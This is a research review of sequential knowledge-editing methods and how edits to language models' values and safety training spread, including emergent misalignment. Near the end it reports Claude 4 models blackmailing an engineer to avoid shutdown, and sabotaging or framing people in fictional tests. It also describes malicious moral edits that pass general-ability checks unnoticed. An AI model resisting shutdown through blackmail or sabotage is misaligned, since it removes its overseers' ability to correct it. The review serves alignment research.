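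They tested this early stopping with 10,000 CounterFact edits, applied in batches of 100. On Llama-3-8B, it raised the combined score from 50 to 57 for MEMIT, from 62 to 73 for AlphaEdit and from 66 to 74 for EMMET. It also cut the time per edit by 39–76% across the methods and models they tried. But MEMIT's score on GPT-2 XL fell slightly, from 74.2 to 73.7.

Their second remedy addresses weight growth. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the norms of the edited matrices had roughly doubled with AlphaEdit and grown more than tenfold with MEMIT. They attribute the harm to how a model combines its layers. It adds up their outputs and rescales the total before predicting the next word. Suppose two layers contribute perpendicular vectors of length 1. Rescaling their sum to length 1 shrinks each contribution to a length of 0.71. If the first vector becomes ten times as long, the second layer's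 contribution shrinks to 0.10, although nobody has edited that layer.

In the unedited Llama-3-8B, the vectors from layer 8 made up about 1% of the combined length of all the contributions. After 10,000 edits, they made up 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. Together, the five layers that MEMIT edited made up 85%. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking". The extra influence helps the new facts override what the rest of the model contributes, but the model's other skills depend on those contributions.

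To limit the growth, they added a penalty to MEMIT proportional to the squared norm of the difference between the edited and original weights. The table shows the results on Llama-3-8B after 10,000 edits. The last column measures the variety of word sequences in the model's text, so a low figure means repetitive text.

| Method | Combined score | Variety of generated text |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 50 | 373 |
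| MEMIT with early stopping | 57 | 561 |
| MEMIT with weight penalty | 72 | 367 |
| MEMIT with both (ENCORE) | 74 | 524 |

The penalty accounted for most of the improvement in the combined score, but on its own it left the model's text as repetitive as before. Early stopping removed most of the repetition. Llama-3-8B needed both remedies to keep its scores on six tests of general ability, including MMLU, through all 10,000 edits, while Llama-2-7B needed only the penalty. Adding the penalty to AlphaEdit or EMMET helped much less than adding it to MEMIT, so the best remedy seems to depend on how an editing method damages the model. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) links collapse to disruption of the directions in which the original weight matrix acts most strongly, so the total size of the weights isn't the only property that matters.

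### How the causes reinforce each other

Interference and growth do more damage together than the separate examples suggest. With 2,500 edits of equal size, overlaps of 0.02 and random signs, the typical error is 0.02 × √2,500, or the size of one edit. If each edit is instead 0.2% larger than the last, the typical error is about 47 times the size of the first edit, and most of it comes from the last few hundred edits. Growing edits can therefore ruin a model even when the signs of the errors are random. This may explain how a model can collapse suddenly even though its overlaps average zero.

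A long sequence of edits is therefore not harmful in itself. If the updates stay perpendicular and their size stays bounded, the weights grow slowly, as in the first row of the norm table. Ma and colleagues proved that updates approach this condition under "lifelong normalisation", provided the method also penalises large weight changes. UltraEdit and StableEdit both use this technique, which keeps rescaling the features behind each edit as the model changes. On Qwen2.5-7B, UltraEdit's performance still dropped sharply between 400,000 and 500,000 factual edits, while Ma and colleagues found that StableEdit remained much more stable.

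### Which causes should carry over to value edits?

None of these studies edited moral judgements, so the answer has to be an inference from their results on facts.

Interference is probably worse for value edits than for factual ones. A factual edit usually takes its key from a name, such as "Eiffel Tower". A judgement about cheating has to apply to many situations, including ones described without the word "cheating". An edit that works across them must respond to a wide range of keys, so it will probably overlap more with other moral situations. Some of that overlap lets the edit generalise, but it also changes judgements that the developer wanted to keep.

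Value edits may also resemble each other more than factual edits do. Facts have a huge variety of answers, while many moral judgements come down to a few verdicts, such as "wrong" or "acceptable". A developer who wants a more cautious model might make dozens of edits that all push towards caution. The closest evidence that this similarity would matter comes from Cao and colleagues, who found more interference on CounterFact than on ZsRE and attributed it to CounterFact's similar answers.

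Together, these two effects could make even a short sequence of edits very damaging. Suppose a developer makes 50 value edits of equal size, with overlaps of 0.2 and an average similarity of 0.5. The squared error is 50 × 0.04 + 2,450 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 51, so the error is about 7 times the size of one edit. For 50 factual edits with overlaps of 0.02 and perpendicular changes, the error would be only 0.14 times the size of one edit. The figures for value edits are assumptions, but researchers could check the overlaps without editing a model by repeating Hu and colleagues' measurements with moral prompts.

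Compound weight growth is probably less of a concern, because developers are unlikely to make thousands of value edits. At 0.2% per edit, 50 edits would increase the norm by about 10%. Also, the equation from Liu and colleagues describes only locate-then-edit updates, and developers usually change values through fine-tuning, including LoRA. Fine-tuning can still produce the steady growth in the second row of the norm table if successive rounds push the weights in the same direction.

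Overconfidence could also arise with any other method that keeps raising the probability of a chosen answer. It may be more serious for values, because a model may reasonably divide its probability among several verdicts on a contested question. An edit that raises one verdict to 99% removes that uncertainty along with the old judgement. Early stopping would help, but it still makes one verdict the most probable, which goes too far if the developer only wanted to make the model less sure.

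## Which limits on weight changes keep long runs of edits stable?

Each edit adds a matrix to a layer's weights, and this matrix causes both interference and weight growth, so researchers have tried restricting it in several ways. They developed and tested one of the methods below on edits to concepts and the rest on edits to facts. Only one of the studies checked safety behaviour after editing.

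### Directions that stored knowledge leaves free

MEMIT balances two errors, one on the new facts and one on a sample of existing knowledge. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes the second error from the calculation by allowing only weight changes that do not affect the sampled knowledge.

They take 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and collect their keys as the columns of a matrix K₀. A direction that none of these keys uses belongs to the *null space* of K₀. To find such directions, Fang and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and keep those whose eigenvalues are close to zero. They build a projection matrix P from these eigenvectors and multiply every update Δ by it, so that

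(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

Suppose keys have three components and all the sampled facts use only the first two. A new edit has the key (2, 1, 0.5). The projection keeps only the last component, so the edit has to use the row (0, 0, 2), which gives 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the new key and 0 for every sampled one. Without the projection, the shortest row that gives 1 for the new key has length 0.44, so the projected change is about 4.6 times as large.

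Later edits must also leave earlier ones alone. If Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, K₁ holds the new keys and R is the change needed in their outputs, the full update is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The term with Kₚ penalizes changes to earlier edits, and the identity matrix I penalizes large updates. P depends only on the sampled facts, so Fang and colleagues compute it once and reuse it.

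After 2,000 CounterFact edits, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99% of cases with AlphaEdit and 66% with MEMIT. This score compares only two answers, so a ruined model still gets about 50%. On GPT-J, MEMIT already scored 98.6%, which left AlphaEdit little room to improve.

The guarantee allows small errors, because few eigenvalues are exactly zero and Fang and colleagues count any below 0.01 as zero. It also covers only knowledge whose keys resemble the sample. On prompts about subjects closely related to the edited ones, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 89% to 68% over the 2,000 edits.

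Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000, testing the model every 1,000 edits. Performance held steady up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage also varied across newer model families, including Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Phi-3.

Suresh and Hariharan also ran XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses the right requests. Long runs of factual edits worsened refusal behaviour in models that started out reasonably capable. None of the edits concerned safety, so this is alignment drift. But the models also lost general ability, and the worse refusals may result from that loss rather than from a separate change in values.

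### Smaller edits and perpendicular edits

A simpler remedy is to make each edit smaller. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* reports that in GPT-2 XL, the sum of the absolute values of the edited layer's weights grew by 317% over a run of ROME edits and by 61% with MEMIT, while ordinary fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27%. The researchers then set some columns of the update matrix to zero. The more columns they zeroed, the closer the model's internal representations of unrelated tasks came to those of the unedited model.

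Their method, Editing Anchor Compression, looks for the parts of an edit that matter most. In ROME, the new output v* for Llama-3-8B has 4,096 components. The method scores each one by multiplying it by the gradient of the editing loss, a measure of how strongly that component affects the edit's success:

score = v* ⊙ ∇L

The symbol ⊙ means component-by-component multiplication. Components whose scores exceed a threshold in absolute value become the "anchors". The method then retrains the edit on the anchors alone, with a further penalty on size. The researchers set the threshold so that single edits still work.

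The method preserved over 70% of the models' performance on four general tasks when added to ROME and MEMIT, though the loss was still substantial. Smaller edits reduce every term in the interference sum, but the terms keep accumulating. Several of the same researchers later wrote that this method and others like it "only marginally extend the scope of editing".

DeltaEdit, from Cao and colleagues, instead keeps new edits nearly perpendicular to earlier ones when interference is high. This also has a drawback, because projection can remove part of a new edit's intended change. For example, if an earlier edit pushed the layer's output along (1, 0) and a new one needs to push it by (3, 4), projection leaves only (0, 4).

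*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* reports an independent test of DeltaEdit on Llama-3-8B, with 3,000 CounterFact edits applied one at a time. DeltaEdit scored 79% on closely related facts, against 64% for AlphaEdit, and 83% on rephrased prompts, against 85% for AlphaEdit. This suggests that keeping edits perpendicular mainly benefits closely related facts.

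### Protecting the strongest directions

AlphaEdit and DeltaEdit decide what to protect by looking at sampled facts or past edits. The spectral study looks at the weight matrix itself. *Singular value decomposition* splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the input's component along the direction v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and outputs the result along the direction u. The v directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u directions. The *dominant singular directions* are those with the largest singular values, where the layer amplifies its input most.

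The researchers ran three experiments on Llama-3-8B to test whether these directions matter. In the first, they rebuilt the weight matrices from only the components with the largest singular values, which together made up 5% of the sum of all singular values. The model kept about 63% of its original performance on four language tasks. Guessing would account for some of that, because the tasks have only two or three possible answers.

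The second experiment is more convincing. The researchers added random changes of equal size to different groups of directions. Changes to the strongest groups sharply reduced performance, while changes to the weakest had little effect. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor predictor of the harm it does unless its direction is also known.

In the third, they made 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds of 100. The model's scores fell quickly after round 10, and by round 20 it had almost completely collapsed. The dominant directions had turned nearly perpendicular to the originals. The same thing happened more slowly with AlphaEdit, over 10,000 edits. But in the MEMIT run, the similarity between the original and edited dominant parts fell sharply only after about round 15, when performance was already declining, so it is unclear whether the disturbance of these directions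 started the collapse or accompanied it.

REVIVE, the study's remedy, filters an update before applying it. It first expresses the update ΔW in terms of the matrix's own directions:

ΔW = Σ αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where αᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀΔWvⱼ

The coefficient αᵢⱼ is the strength of the new connection from input direction j to output direction i. The filter protects the k strongest directions, with k set so that their singular values make up at least a fraction τ (usually 10%) of the total. It sets αᵢⱼ to zero whenever i or j is among the protected k.

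For example, a matrix might map v₁ to 10u₁ and v₂ to u₂, and an edit might add 0.5 to each of the four connections from v₁ and v₂ to u₁ and u₂. If REVIVE protects the first direction, it removes the three changes that involve v₁ or u₁ and keeps only the one from v₂ to u₂, so the matrix still maps v₁ to exactly 10u₁.

The filter works on the finished update, so a developer can add it to other editing methods. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B, with edits applied in batches of 100. The CounterFact columns again compare two answers, so a ruined model would score roughly 50%.

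| Method | CounterFact edits | Rephrased prompts, CounterFact | Related facts, CounterFact | New answers, ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 9% | 90% | 36% |
| MEMIT | 10,000 | 55% | 48% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 10,000 | 85% | 62% | 83% |
| AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 57% | 52% | 91% |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 10,000 | 90% | 60% | 93% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 20,000 | 80% | 57% | 84% |
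| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 20,000 | 87% | 58% | 93% |

The ZsRE runs had the same lengths, except that the longest stopped at 19,086 edits, the full dataset.

REVIVE prevented the collapse of edit success and preserved general ability much better. After 10,000 edits, models with the filter kept an average of 86% of their performance on language tasks, whereas MEMIT alone had fallen to nearly zero by 3,000 edits and AlphaEdit had collapsed after about 8,000. But knowledge close to the edits was still badly damaged. After 20,000 edits, the score on related facts was only 7 or 8 points above what a collapsed model would get.

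Stronger protection preserves more of those facts but weakens the edits. When the researchers raised τ from 5% to 30% in the 10,000-edit MEMIT run, the score on related facts rose from 60% to 72%, but the score on rephrased prompts fell from 86% to 68%.

REVIVE also greatly reduced weight growth. Over 10,000 MEMIT edits, the weight norm in one layer of GPT-J rose from 106 to about 20,900 without REVIVE's filter, and to 163 with it. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from protecting particular directions and how much from smaller updates. The study doesn't include a control that shrinks updates equally without protecting those directions, which would help separate the two effects.

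### Rotating the weights

Every method so far adds a matrix to the weights. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* introduces MOSE, which multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix Q instead. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, which means that QᵀQ = I. The norm of the weights therefore can't change:

‖QW‖² = tr(WᵀQᵀQW) = tr(WᵀW) = ‖W‖²

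Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The singular values stay the same too, and so does the *condition number*, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest non-zero one. A matrix with a high condition number amplifies some inputs far more than others.

To choose Q, MOSE minimises

λ‖QWK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖QWK₁ − V₁‖²

The first term keeps the outputs for existing knowledge in place, the second moves the outputs for the edited keys towards their targets V₁, and λ sets the balance. To solve this exactly, MOSE puts the current outputs into a matrix A and the desired outputs into a matrix B, weighting the existing knowledge by √λ. It then computes the singular value decomposition BAᵀ = UΣVᵀ and takes Q = UVᵀ. MOSE applies Q to the layer that seems most relevant to the edit and to the two layers next to it.

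After 4,000 single CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, MOSE scored 99% for reliability and 90% for locality, while AlphaEdit scored 90% and 78%. Across four general tasks, models edited with MOSE kept about 96% of their original performance. All the methods did worse on ConceptEdit, a dataset of edits to concepts, where MOSE scored 79% for reliability and 69% for locality. Concepts apply to more situations than individual facts, so these lower scores may be the better guide to value edits.

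Stable norms can't fully explain these results. The researchers showed that a weight matrix's norm and condition number stayed constant when they multiplied it by a series of random orthogonal matrices, but a random rotation would scramble the layer's outputs and destroy what it had stored. Even a well-chosen rotation moves more than its target. In two dimensions, rotating the output (1, 0) to (0, 1) also moves (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The protection for other knowledge comes from the formula's first term, which, like AlphaEdit, depends on a sample of facts.

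MOSE also rotates the dominant output directions, because it multiplies each output direction u by a rotation matrix Q. The spectral study found that random changes to the dominant directions were especially harmful. The two results are compatible if MOSE's rotations are small where existing knowledge is concentrated, but neither study tested this.

### Normalising each edit by the ones before it

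The longest runs use *lifelong normalisation*, which adjusts each edit using statistics from all the edits so far. Ma and colleagues identified it as the feature UltraEdit and RLEdit share, and built StableEdit to strengthen it.

For each edit, these methods compute a gradient g, which gives the direction in which the layer's output should change and how strongly. They keep a running mean m and standard deviation s of these gradients, component by component, and normalise each new one:

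g̃ = (g − m)/s

When a batch of n edits arrives, bringing the total to N, the mean moves part of the way towards the batch's own average ḡ:

m_new = m_old + (n/N)(ḡ − m_old)

Subtracting the mean removes what the edits have in common. Suppose two edits have gradients (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1). They point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. If the mean over many edits is (5, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular. Dividing by s then stops the components that vary most from dominating the update.

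The last step is *ridge regression*, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large solutions. Let H hold the layer's inputs for the batch, and V the output changes calculated from the normalised gradients. The update Δ minimises

‖ΔH − V‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

which gives Δ = VHᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹. UltraEdit computes this directly. RLEdit first passes the normalised gradients through a second network, which it trains on whole sequences of edits. StableEdit follows UltraEdit but also corrects for correlations between the components of the gradients, and it starts with a warm-up of 2,000 edits, or 20,000 for the longest runs.

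Ma and colleagues found that successive updates to GPT-J stayed nearly perpendicular with normalisation but not without it. When they removed normalisation from StableEdit, its reliability after 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B fell from 79% to 39.13%, almost exactly the unedited model's 39.14%. Locality was also almost unchanged from the unedited model. They call this a dramatic collapse, but the updates had become so small that the model had barely changed. The test shows that edits at that step size need normalisation to take effect, but not that larger updates without normalisation would have damaged the model.

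Ma and colleagues scored UltraEdit and RLEdit on the second half of a sequence of edits, once after running the whole sequence and once after running only the second half. The later edits worked better when the earlier ones had been made first, which is the opposite of what interference alone would predict.

The benefit of StableEdit's warm-up seems to come from the statistics it collects, not from its changes to the model. Ma and colleagues replaced the warm-up with 100 examples that updated the running statistics without editing any weights, and the scores differed from the full method's by an average of only 0.5 points. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by measuring gradients in advance.

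Normalisation alone doesn't keep long runs of edits stable. MEND and a related method, MALMEN, also use it, but both failed in most of the 20,000-edit runs. Ma and colleagues attribute these failures to each method's second network, which doesn't adapt as the edited model changes.

### Would value revisions meet the assumptions?

Ma and colleagues assume in their proofs that all the edits are drawn at random from one distribution. They also assume that changes in the average gradient and its spread shrink fast enough over time for the total change to stay finite. Even then, they show that updates become perpendicular only for unrelated edits.

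They can't observe the true drift, so they track how much the running mean and covariance change at each step. These changes do shrink, but the formula for the mean would make its changes shrink anyway. With equal batches, the hundredth batch moves the running mean by only 1% of the gap between it and the batch's average, so the mean could appear to settle while the gradients kept drifting.

The same arithmetic makes the method slow to adapt to a new kind of edit. After 200 batches of facts, a first batch of moral judgements would move the mean only about 0.5% of the way towards that batch's own mean. Ma and colleagues tested a milder switch, from 20,000 edits in one factual dataset to 400 in another. Reliability on the last 400 was 89%, compared with 93% without the switch and 79% for UltraEdit. This is encouraging, but both datasets contain factual questions, the warm-up had already used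 the second one, and no edit reversed an earlier one.

Value revisions would probably fit the assumptions poorly. A developer might make one revision in response to a public survey and the next because of a fault found in use. There would also be far too few revisions to estimate thousands of averages. Warming up on other data may help, since replacing the warm-up edits with medical facts changed StableEdit's scores by only 0.4 points on average. But nobody has shown that factual edits provide suitable statistics for moral ones.

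A more basic problem is that normalisation removes what the edits have in common. For unrelated facts, that shared part mostly causes interference, but if a developer makes 50 edits to encourage caution, it may be the change the developer wants. Normalisation could weaken the broader shift towards caution even if the edits still succeed on their own prompts.

AlphaEdit's formula causes a different problem with revisions. Suppose a developer changes a judgement and later revises it, using the same key k both times. The term that protects earlier edits then opposes the new one. If a is the squared length of the part of k that lies in free directions, the second edit achieves only a/(1 + 2a) of the needed change, which is always less than half. A third version would achieve less than a third. The developer could avoid this by removing the superseded key from Kₚ, but would need a record of which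 edits are still in force.

REVIVE could also block a value edit if the value depends on dominant directions. Such dependence seems more likely for a broad trait such as caution than for a fact such as a building's location, but the spectral study doesn't test this.

### What each method costs

| Method | What it keeps stable | What it gives up or leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Outputs for sampled facts | Needs larger updates and resists reversals |
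| Editing Anchor Compression | The size of each edit | Errors still accumulate, though more slowly |
| DeltaEdit | Independence between edits | Loses part of a new edit that resembles earlier ones |
| REVIVE | The strongest directions in the weights | Loses generalisation as protection increases |
| MOSE | The norm and condition number | Can move unrelated outputs |
| StableEdit | The size and independence of updates | Needs many edits of a similar kind |

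The methods differ widely in computing time. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Ma and colleagues measured about 6 seconds per edit for AlphaEdit, 0.1 for StableEdit including its warm-up, and 0.07 for UltraEdit. MOSE takes about as long as AlphaEdit. REVIVE added 2% to MEMIT's running time on Llama-3-8B. For a few dozen value edits, none of these running times would matter much.

### Do the free directions run out?

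In principle, AlphaEdit and DeltaEdit both run out of free directions as edits accumulate. Suppose keys have 10,000 dimensions and the sampled knowledge occupies 7,000 of them. AlphaEdit then has 3,000 free directions. After 3,000 edits with independent keys, any further edit has to disturb either the sampled knowledge or an earlier edit. DeltaEdit's limit is in the layer's output. An edited layer in Llama-3-8B outputs 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 edits can push its output in mutually perpendicular directions.

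A limit of this kind is unlikely to be the main cause of AlphaEdit's decline after about 5,000 edits, though Suresh and Hariharan suggest it might explain the decline. AlphaEdit still scored 91% on ZsRE after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. Liu and colleagues also kept it from collapsing through 20,877 CounterFact edits by fixing the length of each new output, which created no extra free directions. Weight growth had evidently stopped the method long before it ran out of free directions. Ma and colleagues likewise found that AlphaEdit's updates kept getting larger over 20,000 edits.

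StableEdit doesn't reserve directions, so it can't run out of them, but its accuracy still declines. On WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real changes to Wikidata, its reliability on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 81% after about 17,000 edits to 72% after 500,000, while UltraEdit's fell from 80% to 69%. Both methods stayed fairly steady across 2 million edits from another dataset.

A developer who revises a model's values a few dozen times would stay far below these capacity limits, but revisions on the same topic could still interfere with each other from the start.

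## How far does one change to a model's values spread?

The earlier estimate of how value edits would interfere with one another had to assume how much they overlap, because the studies behind it edited only facts. Experiments on single changes to a model's values give more direct evidence, but their results conflict. Some changes don't carry over even to a rewording of the sentence they were made for, while others alter answers to questions unrelated to the training. The experiments below cover moral judgements, conduct in ethical dilemmas and safety training.

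### Moral edits that stay close to their wording

CounterMoral, the benchmark of moral edits, draws on four ethical theories. Deontology judges acts by rules, utilitarianism judges them by their consequences, virtue ethics judges them by the character they show, and care ethics stresses relationships and other people's needs. For each theory, Ripa and Davies made 300 single edits to GPT-2 XL with each of five methods. Two of the methods, SERAC and IKE, don't change the model's weights. SERAC sends relevant prompts to a second model, and IKE puts examples of the edit in the prompt. The table shows how often the model gave the new judgement, where 1 means always.

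| Method | Original wording | Reworded action | Reworded verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

After a ROME edit to "cheating on an exam demonstrates", the new judgement would usually carry over to "cheating on an exam exemplifies" but not to "committing academic dishonesty demonstrates". Ripa and Davies point out that ROME computes its key from the last token of the action, which the second rewording lacks. They also suggest that models may spread moral reasoning across more of their weights than facts, which would favour LoRA. The first explanation seems sufficient, since ROME did well whenever the action kept its wording. ROME's scores for reworded actions also varied by model, at 0.30 on GPT-2 XL and 0.47 on Llama-2-7B in a smaller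 set of 30 broad actions per theory.

An edit that scores low on a reworded sentence may still have moved the model part of the way towards the new judgement without making it the top answer. These partial shifts accumulate over a long sequence of edits.

All five methods did almost perfectly on locality, but Ripa and Davies call this test limited. For each edit, they used ten prompts about different acts that should keep the original judgement, such as other kinds of dishonesty. Every method scored perfectly on the standard measure, so they switched to the average change in a judgement's probability. No method's average exceeded 0.003.

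This measure can hardly detect a fall in the probability of a word that was already unlikely. If GPT-2 XL gives "dishonesty" a probability of only 0.001 after "Lying on a job application demonstrates", no edit can lower that probability by more than 0.001. A separate check by Ripa and Davies suggests that this happened. They subtracted the new judgement's probability from the old one's in the unedited model. The gap was close to zero for care ethics and virtue ethics, probably because both words were very unlikely, and these theories also had the lowest locality changes. The gap was largest for utilitarianism, which also had the largest locality changes. The near-perfect scores may therefore reflect how rarely the model chose those words more than how little the edits spread.

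Ripa and Davies also used MEMIT to apply many moral edits at once.

| Edits per theory | Original wording | Reworded action | Reworded verb | Average locality change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (broad actions) | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.0012 |
| 300 (specific actions) | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.0013 |

They suggest that MEMIT may benefit from more edits, but the two rows use different actions, so comparing them can't show that. The results show that 300 moral edits can coexist in a small model, at least on their original wording. But the edits were made in batches, so the results don't show what would happen if a developer made them one after another.

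### One edit that shifts many verdicts

Huang and colleagues looked for spread more directly by building BehaviorBench, a set of 1,001 moral scenarios drawn from ten datasets. In each, the model either judges an act or says what it would do. In one scenario, a student describing who contributed what to a group project can either share the credit or exaggerate their own part. They made a single edit to a model's judgement or behaviour, then measured its *moral accuracy*, the share of scenarios in which it gave the answer labelled as moral.

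A single edit shifted moral accuracy in other scenarios, both simple and ambiguous. Benevolent edits could raise accuracy and malicious edits could lower it. Editing judgements and editing behaviour had similar effects. Judgements about justice and virtue were the most sensitive to editing, and judgements about duties were the least.

Huang and colleagues present this spread as a new way to steer a model's overall morality. But their definition of a successful edit requires every answer outside its target to stay the same. By that definition, the wider shift is a failure of locality. If the developer didn't intend the shift, it is also alignment drift after a single edit.

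The size of the drift is hard to judge from moral accuracy alone. Huang and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets, so a model that called every act wrong would score about 50% on simple verdict questions. An edit that taught a model to repeat one verdict could therefore look like a large loss of moral judgement. Factual edits can have a similar effect, since some of the gains in long editing runs probably came from learning an answer format.

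They also tested whether the edits damaged Llama-3-8B's general ability, using four datasets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), NaturalQuestions (factual questions), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and NLI (whether one sentence follows from another). The table shows average accuracy over five single edits.

| Model | BoolQ | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.2% | 33.0% | 99.6% | 85.2% |
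| ROME, benevolent edits | 61.0% | 33.1% | 99.4% | 84.5% |
| Fine-tuning (FT-M), benevolent edits | 61.4% | 32.7% | 99.6% | 85.1% |

Malicious edits changed the scores just as little. Huang and colleagues conclude that such edits would be hard to notice, but two of the four tests are weak evidence for this. A GSM8K score of 99.6% is implausibly high for a model of this size, especially one told to answer without any working, so something was probably wrong with the questions or the scoring. On BoolQ, about 62% of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would match the unedited model's score. The other two tests do suggest that a single edit can change a model's moral answers while leaving its general ability nearly intact.

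ROME's edits barely spread in CounterMoral but spread widely in BehaviorBench. This apparent disagreement is partly due to how spread was measured. A small change to the model can flip its choice between "right" and "wrong" without noticeably changing the probability of a rare word like "dishonesty". The edits also differ. Replacing "dishonesty" with "creativity" has little bearing on most other acts, whereas replacing "wrong" with "acceptable" uses a verdict that applies to nearly all of them.

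### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when narrow training makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident in 2025, when they fine-tuned safety-trained models on insecure code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then gave harmful answers to some ordinary prompts, such as "I am bored". Models trained on matched control data did not, according to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026). Researchers later produced the same effect with other narrow datasets, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

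In the usual test, researchers ask the model eight harmless questions many times. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence cutoff is meant to exclude nonsense.

Misalignment rates are often low, and training on harmless data can also cause misalignment. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports that 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on harmless aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on harmless scatological ones. The paper compares these figures with 4.0% in an earlier study of insecure code. But nearly a quarter of all answers failed the coherence threshold after the aesthetic training, so it had damaged more than the model's values.

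A single rate of misalignment can also hide what kind of change took place. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models, using 13 training datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. They also warn that the usual tests can count lost ability as misalignment. A model can become misaligned on harmless questions without becoming more willing to answer harmful ones. Rao and colleagues tested models that gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions and found no strong signal on StrongREJECT, a test of responses to harmful requests.

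### Why narrow training spreads

Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, said in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that his leading explanation is that training changes the character the model plays. A model trained on bad advice may learn to play someone who gives bad advice, and that character would also behave badly in other situations. Evans added that stronger models are more vulnerable, and that their misalignment can do more harm because they understand more and can carry out more sophisticated plans.

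This account doesn't explain why a model would adopt a whole character instead of just learning to give bad advice on one topic. One reason comes from research by Soligo and colleagues in 2026, which *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) summarises as showing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. A confined change has to make the model behave one way on financial questions and another way everywhere else, but the training data covers only the financial questions, so it doesn't penalise a change that spreads.

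Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, varying the schedule that controls how fast it learns to see whether they could prevent misalignment outside the training topic. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well but behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. In most of their experiments across models and datasets, misalignment rose as the model fitted its narrow training data more closely. A developer therefore can't count on a different learning schedule to keep a change from spreading.

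Zhang and colleagues also examined the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt. Narrow training shifted the activations for training prompts and for unrelated test prompts in similar directions. The shifts were more alike when the two kinds of prompt had overlapped in the model before training, which resembles the interference between factual edits with overlapping keys. The original model's activations also partly predicted which questions would go wrong, accounting for 20–50% of the variation between questions in later alignment scores.

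Another possible explanation is that any further training wears away earlier safety training, exposing habits from the original training on internet text. Zhang and colleagues found partial support for this when they trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions, using the highest-voted answers in one run and the lowest-voted in another. Both runs caused broad misalignment, although the lowest-voted answers caused more. If even good answers can cause misalignment, bad content can't be the whole cause.

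But lost safety training can't be the whole cause either. If narrow training only undid safety training, the retrained models should misbehave on the same questions as a model that never had it. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of only about 0.3 between the two sets of scores, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variation. Domingues and colleagues found that models go wrong in different ways, which also suggests that the content of the training matters.

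### Value training that doesn't spread far enough

Changes that developers want to spread often don't spread far enough. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct its Claude 4 models, which sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, while the dilemmas required the model to act on its own using software tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the training hadn't taught the model how to behave in those situations, so it relied on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

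They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas resembling the test, in all of which the model resisted the temptation. Average misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses, using instructions that prompted the model to discuss its values and ethics. Training on these responses with the instructions removed cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger version of the dataset cut it to about 1%.

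Three million tokens of a very different dataset matched the result from 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas. In this dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, so the model never has to resist temptation itself. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. Normally, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

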